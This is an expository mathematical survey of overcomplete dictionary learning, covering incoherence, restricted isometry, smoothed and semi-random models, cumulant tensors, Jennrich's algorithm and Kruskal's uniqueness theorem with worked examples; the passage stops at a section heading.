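# Learning overcomplete dictionaries between the worst case and the random case: smoothed and semi-random analyses

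## The dictionary learning problem and four ways of choosing its instances

Dictionary learning, also known as sparse coding, is the problem of finding hidden directions from data points that each combine only a few of them. The directions are called atoms, and the full set is the dictionary. Bruno Olshausen and David Field formalised the problem in the 1990s, and engineers have since used learned dictionaries to fill gaps in images, remove noise and blur, and represent speech. Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, give the usual motivation that data should be sparse in the right representation, where every coordinate stands for a meaningful feature.

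Researchers who interpret neural networks now model a network's activations (the numbers its units output for a given input) as combinations of this kind, and treat the atoms as the network's features. The directions they extract may be the true atoms or one of several sets that fit the data equally well, depending on which assumptions about the dictionary and the combinations hold for real activations.

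The difficulty of dictionary learning depends on how its instances are chosen. No algorithm can handle every data set in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the input size) unless P = NP. When the dictionary and the combinations are random, several polynomial-time algorithms find the atoms. Real data fits neither the worst case nor the random case well, so theorists have built models in between. The two main ones are smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to a worst-case dictionary, and semi-random models, in which an adversary controls most of the combinations.

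### Three atoms in the plane

Write the atoms as the columns A_1, …, A_m of an n × m matrix A. Each sample is a vector of n numbers,

y = Ax = x_1A_1 + … + x_mA_m,

where at most k of the coefficients x_1, …, x_m differ from zero. The positions of the non-zero coefficients are the sample's support. The learner sees N samples and knows neither A nor any of the coefficient vectors. Some versions add a small noise vector, y = Ax + e.

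Take n = 2, m = 3 and k = 1, with the atoms

A_1 = (1, 0), A_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), A_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The coefficient vector (3, 0, 0) produces the sample (3, 0), (0, 2, 0) produces (−1, √3), and (0, 0, −1) produces (1/2, √3/2). A plot of a few hundred such samples shows three straight lines through the origin, 60 degrees apart, and reading off their directions solves the problem.

The atoms can be recovered only up to order, sign and scale. Any line in the plot could be called the first. The sample (1/2, √3/2) is A_3 with coefficient −1, but also −A_3 with coefficient 1. Doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves the samples unchanged. Most papers fix the scale by giving every atom length one, which leaves only order and sign undetermined. In *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018) ask for estimates Â_i that, after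 relabelling, lie within a tiny distance of A_i or −A_i for every i.

Two conditions keep the problem from being trivial. First, the dictionary must have fewer atoms than there are samples. Otherwise, as Tillmann (2014) points out in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, each sample can be its own atom, which gives a perfect fit with one coefficient per sample. Second, k must be small compared with n. In the plane with k = 2, for example, any two non-parallel vectors combine to give any point, so every dictionary with two non-parallel atoms fits any data exactly.

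### Overcompleteness, incoherence and restricted isometry

A dictionary is overcomplete when m > n. Its atoms are then linearly dependent, so they cannot all be at right angles to one another. A simple measure of overcompleteness is m/n, which is 1.5 in the example. Barak and colleagues instead use the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. It equals m/n when the atoms spread evenly over all directions, as the three above do, and exceeds m/n when they cluster in some directions.

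Incoherence limits how close any two atoms come to being parallel. A dictionary of unit-length atoms is μ-incoherent if |⟨A_i, A_j⟩| ≤ μ/√n for every pair i ≠ j. The bound is scaled by √n because two random unit vectors in n dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 1/√n. In a random dictionary of m atoms, the largest inner product over all pairs corresponds to μ = O(√log m). With 10,000 random atoms in 1,000 dimensions, a typical inner product is about 0.03 and the largest is about 0.18. Every dictionary is √n-incoherent, so the condition is a meaningful restriction only when μ is well below √n.

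How small can the largest inner product get? The Welch bound, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove in a few lines, puts it at no less than

√((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

The Welch lower bound on coherence is 1/2 for three vectors in the plane, and the example attains it. For 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.03, about a sixth of the coherence of a random dictionary.

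Incoherence concerns pairs of atoms. The restricted isometry property, or RIP, concerns groups of k. A has the (k, δ)-RIP if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k non-zero entries. (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan state it without the squares, which changes δ by roughly a factor of two.) In the example, x = (1, 1, 0) has squared length 2 and Ax has squared length 1, while x = (1, −1, 0) also has squared length 2 and Ax has squared length 3. So δ = 1/2 at k = 2. At k = 3 the property collapses, since the three atoms sum to zero and A maps the vector (1, 1, 1) to nothing.

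RIP makes the easier half of the problem tractable, which is finding x when A is known. This task, called sparse recovery, is NP-hard in general. But if A has the RIP for 2k-sparse vectors with δ below 1/3, Bandeira and colleagues show that the true x is the unique solution of Az = y with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a linear program can find. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The three atoms fail it at k = 1, yet the method still works there, because every other coefficient vector for A_1 is (1, 0, 0) plus a nonzero multiple of (1, 1, 1), and so has a larger sum of absolute values.

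Random matrices have the RIP for k almost proportional to n. For Gaussian entries, *Restricted Isometries for Partial Random Circulant Matrices* (2010) gives the condition n ≥ Cδ⁻²k log(m/k) for some constant C. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan quote a version with δ⁻¹ in place of δ⁻². That condition is too weak for small δ, because a group of k random atoms stretches and shrinks vectors by a factor of about 1 ± √(k/n). But they take δ to be the inverse of a power of log n, so the error affects their result only by logarithmic factors.

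Incoherence implies the RIP, but only for much smaller k. If no inner product exceeds c, then the (k, 1/3)-RIP holds for k up to 1/(3c), which is √n/(3μ) in the notation above. For the random dictionary of 10,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, this guarantees the RIP only for k = 1. Even a dictionary that met the Welch bound would reach only k = 11. Mathematicians call this limit the square-root bottleneck, and the one unconditional explicit construction that exceeds it reaches only k ≈ n^(1/2+ε) for a small ε. A theorem that assumes the RIP therefore covers combinations of more atoms, but checking the RIP is NP-hard in general, whereas anyone can check incoherence by computing all the inner products.

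### Who chooses the dictionary, the supports and the values

An instance consists of a dictionary, a support for each sample, and the values of the non-zero coefficients. A model of instances specifies whether each of these is random or chosen by an adversary, an imagined opponent who tries to make the problem as hard as possible.

| Model | Dictionary | Supports | Coefficient values |
|---|---|---|---|
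| Worst case | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Fully random | Chance, or any incoherent matrix | Chance | Chance |
| Smoothed | Adversary, then random noise on every atom | Chance, under the theorem's own assumptions | Chance, under the theorem's own assumptions |
| Semi-random | Any incoherent matrix | Chance for a small fraction of samples, adversary for the rest | Chance |

In the worst case, the learner receives arbitrary data and must find the A and the coefficients that reproduce it with the fewest non-zero entries. Tillmann proved this NP-hard even for m = n, by a short reduction from matrix sparsification, which was already known to be NP-hard. Given a matrix M, matrix sparsification asks for an invertible B that gives BM as few non-zero entries as possible. A dictionary learner that receives M as its data returns an invertible A and coefficients X with AX = M. Then X = A⁻¹M,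 so B = A⁻¹ solves the sparsification problem. Under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm even gets within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the optimum, for any ε > 0.

In the fully random model, each atom is active with probability about k/m, nearly independently of the others, and each active coefficient is drawn from a symmetric distribution such as uniform on ±1. The dictionary may also be random, but most theorems require only that it be incoherent. Daniel Spielman, Huan Wang and John Wright proved the first polynomial-time guarantee, for square dictionaries (m = n). Two groups, one including Sanjeev Arora and the other Alekh Agarwal, then independently proved guarantees for the overcomplete case (m > n).

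The weak point is the assumption of random supports, which Bandeira and colleagues note is hard to justify for real signals. For example, the large wavelet coefficients of natural images cluster along edges in tree-like patterns.

Smoothed analysis and the semi-random model relax different parts of the random model. Smoothed analysis, as applied to this problem, adds a small random perturbation to A. The semi-random model does not randomise A, only the supports of a few samples, which may be a vanishing fraction of the data.

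Neither model contains the other, as two cases show. In the first, two atoms are always active together, with independent standard Gaussian coefficients. Replacing A_1 and A_2 with (A_1 + A_2)/√2 and (A_1 − A_2)/√2 leaves the distribution of the samples unchanged. Barak and colleagues use this kind of rotation to show that recovery is impossible in this case. Adding noise to A does not help, because the noisy pair has the same ambiguity. A few samples with random supports do help, because some of them contain one atom without the other.

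Suppose instead that the adversary makes two atoms identical. The semi-random theorems exclude this case by requiring incoherence. The smoothed model allows it, and the noise then separates the two atoms by a small distance. They remain almost parallel, so an algorithm for this model has to work without incoherence.

### Perturbing the atoms

Smoothed analysis comes from linear programming, the task of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The simplex method solves such problems by moving from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow. It is fast in practice, but for almost every deterministic rule for choosing the next corner, some inputs take exponentially many steps. In *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng (2001) proposed measuring an algorithm by its expected running time on a slightly noisy version of an input, maximised over all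 inputs. This becomes worst-case analysis as the noise shrinks to zero, and average-case analysis when the noise is much larger than the input. They proved that a simplex method runs in polynomial time in this sense.

Their bound grows with the 86th power of the number of constraints, the 55th power of the number of variables and the 30th power of the inverse noise size. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reduces this to a power of the logarithm of the number of constraints, the 11/4 power of the number of variables and the square root of the inverse noise size. The dependence on noise size is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

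*Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) extended the idea to tensors, which are arrays with ℓ indices instead of a matrix's two. Tensors are relevant to dictionary learning because suitable averages over the samples form a tensor built from the atoms. The outer product u ⊗ v ⊗ w of three vectors is the three-index array whose entry at position (a, b, c) is u_a v_b w_c, and the vectors are its factors. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, states the model as follows.

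1. An adversary picks the factors u_i^(1), …, u_i^(ℓ) for each i from 1 to m. Together they define the tensor T, the sum over i of u_i^(1) ⊗ … ⊗ u_i^(ℓ).
2. Every factor receives its own ρ-perturbation: independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance ρ²/n in each of its n coordinates.
3. The perturbed factors define a new tensor T̃ in the same way.
4. The algorithm receives T̃ + E, where E is a small error that may again be adversarial.

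The goal is to recover the perturbed factors, up to order and scale. Since the noise has n coordinates of variance ρ²/n, it moves a factor by about ρ. With ρ = 0.1, two factors that start out identical end up about 0.14 apart. The theory covers ρ down to an inverse polynomial in n. E is the error from estimating the tensor from finitely many samples, and each of its entries must be smaller than some inverse polynomial in n and 1/ρ. In dictionary learning the ℓ factors of each term are all the same atom, so the same noise appears ℓ times, which makes the proofs harder.

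A second way to add noise is to perturb every entry of T independently. For n = 100 and ℓ = 3, each term of the sum has 300 coordinates to perturb, while the tensor has a million entries. Noise on the factors leaves T̃ a sum of m outer products, which is the structure the algorithm is designed to find, whereas independent noise on the entries obscures that structure.

The difference also determines whether worst-case hardness applies. The hard problems listed in *Most Tensor Problems Are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2009) include computing the rank of a three-index tensor (the least number of outer products that sum to it) and finding the single outer product closest to it. If an algorithm could decompose any tensor after random noise was added to its entries, one could add noise to a hard worst-case tensor, run the algorithm, and get a good approximate answer to the original problem. Vijayaraghavan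 concludes that entry-wise smoothing is unlikely to make the problem easy.

That trick fails for noise on the factors, because adding the noise would require knowing the factors, which the algorithm is meant to find. Bhaskara, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out more generally in *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* that no change to the input can simulate a perturbation of the hidden parameters, so the known hardness results do not limit this kind of smoothed analysis. Decomposing a tensor into m outer products is NP-hard in the worst case once m reaches 6n, but with perturbed factors and ℓ = 5, a polynomial-time algorithm can handle m of order n².

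The same fact limits the model's guarantees for real data. Adding noise to a data set does not bring it into the smoothed model, so using the model means making an assumption about where the dictionary came from. Spielman and Teng could justify perturbing a linear program by the imprecision in the low-order digits of its data. Nobody measures a dictionary and enters it with rounding errors, so the justification for perturbing it is a looser intuition that the parameters behind real data are seldom in a worst-case configuration.

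## How a tensor built from samples reveals the dictionary

To use a tensor algorithm, a dictionary learner must build the tensor from its samples by averaging products of their coordinates. Averages of products of two coordinates make up the covariance matrix, which does not determine the atoms, but averages of products of more coordinates usually do.

### Why the covariance is not enough

Suppose that the coefficients x_1, …, x_m are independent, each with mean zero and variance one. The average of yyᵀ over many samples then approaches

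E[yyᵀ] = AAᵀ = A_1A_1ᵀ + … + A_mA_mᵀ.

If O is any m × m orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), then OOᵀ is the identity, so (AO)(AO)ᵀ = AOOᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ. The columns of AO are generally a different set of m directions, but they give the same covariance. For the three atoms in the plane, AAᵀ is 3/2 times the identity, and rotating all three atoms by the same angle leaves it unchanged.

Statisticians call this the rotation problem. Ankur Moitra's textbook chapter *Tensor Decompositions* illustrates it with Charles Spearman's attempt to explain the marks of 1,000 students on ten tests by two hidden abilities. This meant writing the 1,000 × 10 matrix of marks, M, as ABᵀ, where A and B have two columns each. But M also equals (AO)(OᵀBᵀ) for every 2 × 2 orthogonal matrix O, so even if the two abilities exist, the factorisation may return an arbitrary mixture of them.

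The covariance does suffice when the atoms are at right angles and their coefficients have different variances. *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition* (Goyal, Vempala and Xiao, 2014) gives the example of points spread evenly inside a rotated box with unequal sides, where the eigenvectors of the covariance point along the sides. If the box is a cube, every direction has the same variance, so the eigenvectors don't identify the sides. Fourth moments still distinguish the directions. For points spread evenly over a square and scaled to variance one, the average fourth power of the coordinate is 1.8 along a side and 2.4 along a diagonal.

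### The fourth cumulant of a sample

A fourth moment of y mixes the contributions of single atoms with products of variances. The fourth cumulant is the fourth moment with those products removed. For a number x with mean zero it is

κ(x) = E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])²,

which is zero for a Gaussian. For the vector y it is an array with four indices, whose entry at position (a, b, c, d) is

E[y_a y_b y_c y_d] − E[y_a y_b]E[y_c y_d] − E[y_a y_c]E[y_b y_d] − E[y_a y_d]E[y_b y_c].

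Each sample coordinate is a sum y_a = A_{a1}x_1 + … + A_{am}x_m, where A_{ai} is coordinate a of atom i. Substituting these sums for y_a, y_b, y_c and y_d turns the first expectation into a sum of terms A_{ai}A_{bj}A_{cr}A_{ds} E[x_i x_j x_r x_s]. If a coefficient appears only once in x_i x_j x_r x_s, the expectation is zero, because that coefficient has mean zero and is independent of the others. The surviving terms contain either one coefficient four times, which gives E[x_i⁴], or two different coefficients twice each, which gives the product of their variances.

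Two pairs can form in three ways, since a can share its coefficient with b, c or d. The three subtracted products cancel exactly these terms. Each subtracted product also contains a term in which both pairs are the same coefficient x_i, worth (E[x_i²])². Subtracting that three times from E[x_i⁴] leaves κ_i, the fourth cumulant of x_i. The fourth cumulant of y is therefore

κ_1 A_1 ⊗ A_1 ⊗ A_1 ⊗ A_1 + … + κ_m A_m ⊗ A_m ⊗ A_m ⊗ A_m.

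The same identity holds at every order. In *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, Wang and Seigal (2024) write the cumulant of order d as the sum of the d-fold outer products of the atoms, each weighted by the d-th cumulant of its coefficient. Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of y = Ax with independent coefficients that need not be sparse. If the coefficients depend on one another, the cumulant also contains cross terms between atoms.

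Cumulants of independent variables add, and a Gaussian's cumulants above order two are zero. So if the noise e is Gaussian and independent of x, y = Ax + e has the same fourth cumulant as Ax, whatever the covariance of e. For the same reason, an atom with a Gaussian coefficient contributes nothing to the tensor.

Sparse coefficients have small weights. Let x be +1 or −1 with total probability p, and 0 otherwise. Then E[x²] and E[x⁴] both equal p, so

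κ = p − 3p².

At p = 0.01 this weight is 0.0097. Even a learner who could observe x directly would need roughly 10,000 samples to estimate it to within 10%, since x is non-zero in only about 100 of them. The weight peaks at 1/12 when p = 1/6, returns to zero at p = 1/3 and is negative beyond that. At p = 1/3 the atom vanishes from the fourth cumulant, although its coefficient is far from Gaussian. It reappears at order six, where the cumulant p − 15p² + 30p³ equals −2/9. Some higher order always works, because every non-Gaussian variable has infinitely many non-zero cumulants, by a theorem of Marcinkiewicz that Goyal and colleagues cite.

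The fourth cumulant can fail to determine the atoms even when all the weights κ_i are non-zero. In a direction u, the fourth cumulant of ⟨u, y⟩ is the sum of κ_i⟨u, A_i⟩⁴. The lecture notes *Tensor decomposition* (Tian, 2021) describe dictionary learning as estimating a polynomial of this kind and extracting the A_i from it. For the three atoms in the plane with equal weights, however, the sum of ⟨u, A_i⟩⁴ is 9/8 for every unit vector u, so the fourth cumulant, like the covariance, gives no information about how the atoms are rotated together. The sum of sixth powers does vary with u, from a maximum of 33/32 along an atom to a minimum of 27/32 halfway between two of their lines.

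*Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (Xiao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement for any number q of equally spaced lines in the plane and shows that no cumulant of order below 2q depends on the rotation. It assumes a fixed, non-sparse coefficient distribution and a learner who knows everything except the rotation angle. With ten lines 18 degrees apart, any estimator still needs about 60 million samples to guarantee an error below 4.5 degrees with probability 3/4. Sparsity can make the same lines easy to find, since with k = 1 they are visible in a plot of the samples.

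### Jennrich's algorithm

Once the learner has a suitable tensor, it has to split it into its terms. The standard method works on a three-index tensor

T = u_1 ⊗ v_1 ⊗ w_1 + … + u_m ⊗ v_m ⊗ w_m.

This method is known as Jennrich's algorithm or simultaneous diagonalisation. *Tensor Decompositions* traces it to a working paper in which Harshman credited Robert Jennrich with a theorem that the decomposition is unique. The proof constructs the decomposition, but nobody presented it as an algorithm at the time. Later authors mostly cited a stronger uniqueness theorem by Kruskal, whose proof is not constructive, and researchers in several fields then rediscovered the method.

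The method requires that the vectors u_1, …, u_m are linearly independent, that v_1, …, v_m are linearly independent, and that no two of the w_i are parallel. T can be viewed as a stack of matrices T_1, T_2, …, called slices, one for each value of the third index.

1. Draw two random vectors a and b. Use their entries as weights to add up the slices, which gives M_a = a_1T_1 + a_2T_2 + … and M_b = b_1T_1 + b_2T_2 + …. These are random contractions of T.
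2. Compute the eigenvectors of M_aM_b† that have non-zero eigenvalues, where † marks the pseudoinverse (the ordinary inverse when the matrix has one). They are the u_i, up to scale.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of (M_b†M_a)ᵀ that have non-zero eigenvalues. They are the v_i, up to scale.
4. Pair each u_i with the v_i that has the same eigenvalue.
5. Insert the pairs into the formula for T and solve the resulting linear equations for the w_i.

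To see why this works, let U and V be the matrices with columns u_i and v_i. Adding up slices with weights a turns the term u_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ w_i into the matrix ⟨a, w_i⟩u_iv_iᵀ. So M_a = UD_aVᵀ, where D_a is diagonal with entries ⟨a, w_i⟩, and M_b = UD_bVᵀ in the same way. Since the columns of U and of V are independent, V cancels in the product:

M_aM_b† = UD_aD_b⁻¹U†.

Each u_i is an eigenvector of this matrix, with eigenvalue ⟨a, w_i⟩/⟨b, w_i⟩. Because no two w_i are parallel, these eigenvalues are all different with probability one. If two of them were equal, any linear combination of their eigenvectors would also be an eigenvector, and the rotation problem would return.

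The same calculation gives (M_b†M_a)ᵀ = VD_aD_b⁻¹V†, with the same eigenvalues. (The summary of the algorithm by Vijayaraghavan pairs reciprocal eigenvalues. That rule belongs to the version in *Tensor Decompositions*, which uses (M_a†M_b)ᵀ; for the matrices above the eigenvalues are equal, as Bhaskara and colleagues have it.)

Step 5 has only one solution because the matrices u_iv_iᵀ are linearly independent. Suppose some combination of them were zero, with a non-zero weight on u_1v_1ᵀ. Multiplying it by a vector orthogonal to every v_i except v_1 would leave a non-zero multiple of u_1, but the product must be zero. The scales of the eigenvectors are unknown, and the w_i compensate for them.

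### A 2 × 2 × 2 example

Write [1 2; 0 1] for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and take

u_1 = (1, 0), v_1 = (1, 1), w_1 = (1, 1),
u_2 = (1, 1), v_2 = (0, 1), w_2 = (1, 2).

The algorithm receives only the two slices, T_1 = [1 2; 0 1] and T_2 = [1 3; 0 2].

T_1 alone has many decompositions, including u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ and (1, 0)(1, 2)ᵀ + (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ. The second slice, T_2, rules out the latter decomposition, because any weighted sum of the matrices (1, 0)(1, 2)ᵀ and (0, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ has a top row that is a multiple of (1, 2), and the top row of T_2 is (1, 3).

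To keep the arithmetic short, use a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0) in place of random vectors, so that M_a = T_2 and M_b = T_1. Then

M_aM_b⁻¹ = [1 1; 0 2],

which has eigenvector (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 2. These are u_1 and u_2. Next,

(M_b⁻¹M_a)ᵀ = [1 0; −1 2],

which has eigenvector (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and eigenvector (0, 1) with eigenvalue 2. These are v_1 and v_2, and equal eigenvalues pair them correctly. The linear equations then give T_1 = u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ and T_2 = u_1v_1ᵀ + 2u_2v_2ᵀ. Reading off the weights for each pair gives w_1 = (1, 1) and w_2 = (1, 2).

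### How much error the algorithm tolerates

As in the smoothed model, the input is T + E, where E is the sampling error. The effect of E depends on the condition numbers of U and V. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it is infinite when the columns are linearly dependent. For example, a matrix whose columns are two unit vectors 0.14 radians apart has a condition number of about 14.

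Vijayaraghavan's guarantee assumes that U and V have condition number at most K, that any two of the w_i are at least δ apart after scaling to length one, and that every entry of E is at most ε‖T‖ divided by a certain polynomial in K, 1/δ and the dimensions of T. Here ‖T‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of T. Under these assumptions, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability over a and b, returns every term u_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ w_i to within ε‖T‖.

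Because M_aM_b† is not symmetric, a small change to it can move its eigenvectors a long way or even leave it without a full set of eigenvectors. The proof avoids both problems because the random choice of a and b keeps the gap between the eigenvalues ⟨a, w_i⟩/⟨b, w_i⟩ above an inverse polynomial.

The theorem leaves its polynomial unspecified. Koiran and Saha (2024), in *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time*, work out explicit bounds for the symmetric case u_i = v_i = w_i. If the condition number and the required accuracy are polynomial in n, their version takes O(n³) arithmetic operations, which is proportional to the number of entries in the tensor. But their proof tolerates much less noise. The permitted error is one over a quasi-polynomial in n, so it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of n. They suspect that a more careful analysis would allow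 more noise. An earlier result showed that a class of similar deterministic algorithms is numerically unstable, and they attribute their positive result mainly to the random choice of contractions.

### Flattening: more atoms than dimensions

In dictionary learning, the obvious choice is u_i = v_i = A_i, with w_i a multiple of A_i. The algorithm then requires linearly independent atoms and hence m ≤ n, which excludes every overcomplete dictionary.

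The eigenvectors of M_aM_b⁻¹ do not recover the three atoms in the plane. The slices of A_1 ⊗ A_1 ⊗ A_1 + A_2 ⊗ A_2 ⊗ A_2 + A_3 ⊗ A_3 ⊗ A_3 are [3/4 0; 0 −3/4] and [0 −3/4; −3/4 0]. With a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0) again, M_aM_b⁻¹ is [0 1; −1 0], a quarter turn, which has no real eigenvectors. Other choices of a and b give other rotations, up to scale. In any case, a 2 × 2 matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only two eigenvectors, up to scale, so it could not give all three atoms.

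Some algorithms handle slightly more than n atoms without changing the tensor. Kruskal's theorem guarantees a unique decomposition of an n × n × n tensor with up to 3n/2 − 1 terms in general position. Finding that decomposition in polynomial time was an open problem from 1977 until *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) gave a randomised algorithm. The algorithm's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and an exactly known tensor, so it does not yet apply to a tensor estimated from samples. If it did, it would allow only about 1.5 times as many atoms.

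A tensor with more indices allows many more atoms. Take the order-5 tensor with terms A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_i and regroup its indices without changing any numbers. The entry at position (a, b, c, d, e) moves to row (a, b), column (c, d) and slice e. This operation, called flattening, gives a tensor of size n² × n² × n with terms

(A_i ⊗ A_i) ⊗ (A_i ⊗ A_i) ⊗ A_i,

where A_i ⊗ A_i now stands for the list of all n² products of two coordinates of A_i. The matrix whose columns are A_1 ⊗ A_1, …, A_m ⊗ A_m is the Khatri–Rao product A ⊙ A. More generally, column i of A ⊙ B is the tensor product of column i of A and column i of B.

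Jennrich's algorithm applies to the flattened tensor with A ⊙ A in place of both U and V. It then needs the vectors A_i ⊗ A_i, rather than the atoms, to be linearly independent. Each A_i ⊗ A_i, arranged as an n × n matrix, is the symmetric matrix A_iA_iᵀ, and symmetric n × n matrices form a space of dimension n(n + 1)/2. The limit on the number of atoms therefore rises from n to n(n + 1)/2. For n = 1,000, it rises from 1,000 atoms to 500,500.

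Raising the order makes the tensor larger. In 1,000 dimensions, an order-5 tensor has 10¹⁵ entries. Vijayaraghavan notes that estimating the moments of order ℓ to inverse polynomial accuracy takes n^{O(ℓ)} samples, so the number of samples needed can also grow quickly with the order.

The learner can use the fifth cumulant of y as the order-5 tensor unless the coefficients are symmetric about zero, which makes every odd-order cumulant zero. In that case, the learner can use the sixth cumulant, flattened to n² × n² × n² so that all three factors are A ⊙ A. For the coefficient that is ±1 with probability p = 0.01, the order-six weight is 0.0085, close to the order-four weight of 0.0097. As p increases, however, the order-six weight reaches zero first, near p = 0.079.

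The three atoms in the plane can be recovered at order six. The inner product of A_i ⊗ A_i and A_j ⊗ A_j is ⟨A_i, A_j⟩², which is 1/4 for each pair of these atoms. So A ⊙ A is a 4 × 3 matrix with singular values 1.22, 0.87 and 0.87, and its condition number is √2. Jennrich's algorithm returns its three columns up to scale. One column, (1/4, −√3/4, −√3/4, 3/4), rearranges into the matrix [1/4 −√3/4; −√3/4 3/4]. Every column of that matrix is a multiple of A_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), which gives the atom up to sign.

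If the coefficients' cumulants are not too close to zero, stability depends only on the least singular value σ of A ⊙ A. For unit-length atoms, the largest singular value of A ⊙ A is at most √m, so the condition number is at most √m/σ. A large enough σ also keeps any two third factors from being nearly parallel, because two nearly parallel atoms would give A ⊙ A two nearly equal columns and so a small σ. σ can be zero even when no two atoms are parallel, but if it is at least an inverse polynomial in n, estimating the cumulant to inverse polynomial accuracy is enough to recover every atom.

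## Uniqueness for almost every dictionary and recovery from noisy data

Jennrich's algorithm recovers the atoms from a flattened tensor if the columns of A ⊙ A are linearly independent. Weaker conditions, which almost every dictionary meets, also guarantee that a tensor has only one decomposition. But a learner has only an estimate of the tensor, and the tensors of two quite different dictionaries can differ by less than the error in that estimate.

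### Kruskal's theorem

The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent, whereas the ordinary rank is the largest k such that at least one set of k columns is. The three atoms in the plane have Kruskal rank 2, because any two of them are independent. A fourth atom equal to the first would leave the ordinary rank at 2 but lower the Kruskal rank to 1.

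Take a tensor with m terms u_i ⊗ v_i ⊗ w_i, and let k_U, k_V and k_W be the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices of factors. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that if

k_U + k_V + k_W ≥ 2m + 2,

then the tensor has no decomposition with fewer than m terms and only one with m terms, up to order and scale. Jennrich's requirements are the special case in which the Kruskal ranks are m, m and at least 2.

Kruskal's condition for a tensor with ℓ indices requires the ℓ Kruskal ranks to add up to at least 2m + ℓ − 1. At order 4, the ranks for the three atoms in the plane add up to 8, but the condition requires 9, and rotating the atoms together does not change their fourth cumulant. At order 5, the ranks add up to the required 10, so the tensor determines the atoms. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes.

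An example with five atoms in four dimensions, any four of them linearly independent, shows the idea of the proof. Let T be the sum of A_i ⊗ A_i ⊗ A_i. Each of the three factors has Kruskal rank 4, so the ranks add up to 12, exactly the 2 × 5 + 2 that Kruskal's theorem requires for uniqueness. Jennrich's algorithm does not apply because the five atoms are linearly dependent.

1. Choose a vector x and add up the slices of T with the entries of x as weights. This gives the matrix ⟨x, A_1⟩A_1A_1ᵀ + … + ⟨x, A_5⟩A_5A_5ᵀ, whose rank the learner can compute without knowing the atoms.
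2. For most x the rank is 4. If x is at right angles to three of the atoms, only two terms survive and the rank is 2.
3. The converse also holds: the rank is 2 or less only if at least three terms vanish. Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, prove this from the Kruskal ranks. Five atoms contain ten groups of three, so the vectors x that give low rank form ten lines.
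4. The vectors at right angles to A_1 fill a three-dimensional space, which contains six of the ten lines, one for each group that includes A_1. The same is true of the other four atoms, and no other three-dimensional space contains six of the lines.
5. The learner finds the five spaces that contain six lines each. The direction perpendicular to each space is an atom.

The ranks in step 1 depend only on T, so any decomposition of T into five terms must have the same atoms. Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan turned this argument into an algorithm in *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem*. Their algorithm has to find every line, and there are about 10⁴⁰ lines when the dictionary has 149 atoms in 100 dimensions, the most that Kruskal's condition allows in that dimension. Sivan's later polynomial-time algorithm avoids this search.

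Kruskal's condition covers some dictionaries on which flattening and Jennrich's algorithm fail. In 16 dimensions, let the first 16 atoms be the coordinate directions and the other 16 be the columns of an orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/4. The largest inner product between two atoms is 1/4 = 1/√n, so the dictionary is very incoherent. But the matrices A_iA_iᵀ of the first 16 atoms add up to the identity, and so do those of the last 16, so the 32 columns of A ⊙ A are dependent. (Vijayaraghavan sets a general version as an exercise.) This is the only linear relation among the columns and it involves all of them, so any 31 are independent. Any four atoms are also independent because their inner products are so small. For the order-5 tensor, flattened to three factors, the sum in Kruskal's condition is therefore at least 31 + 31 + 4 = 66, which is exactly the required 2 × 32 + 2, so the tensor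 determines the dictionary even though Jennrich's algorithm cannot find it.

Computing a Kruskal rank is NP-hard, so no known algorithm checks the condition efficiently for every dictionary. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021), by Benjamin Lovitz and Fedor Petrov, gives a more general condition that uses only ordinary ranks. For every group of s ≥ 2 terms, the ranks of the three factor matrices restricted to that group must add up to at least 2s + 2. Sivan shows how to check this condition in polynomial time, so a learner with an exact tensor can decompose it and then certify that no other decomposition has as few terms.

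### What "almost every dictionary" means

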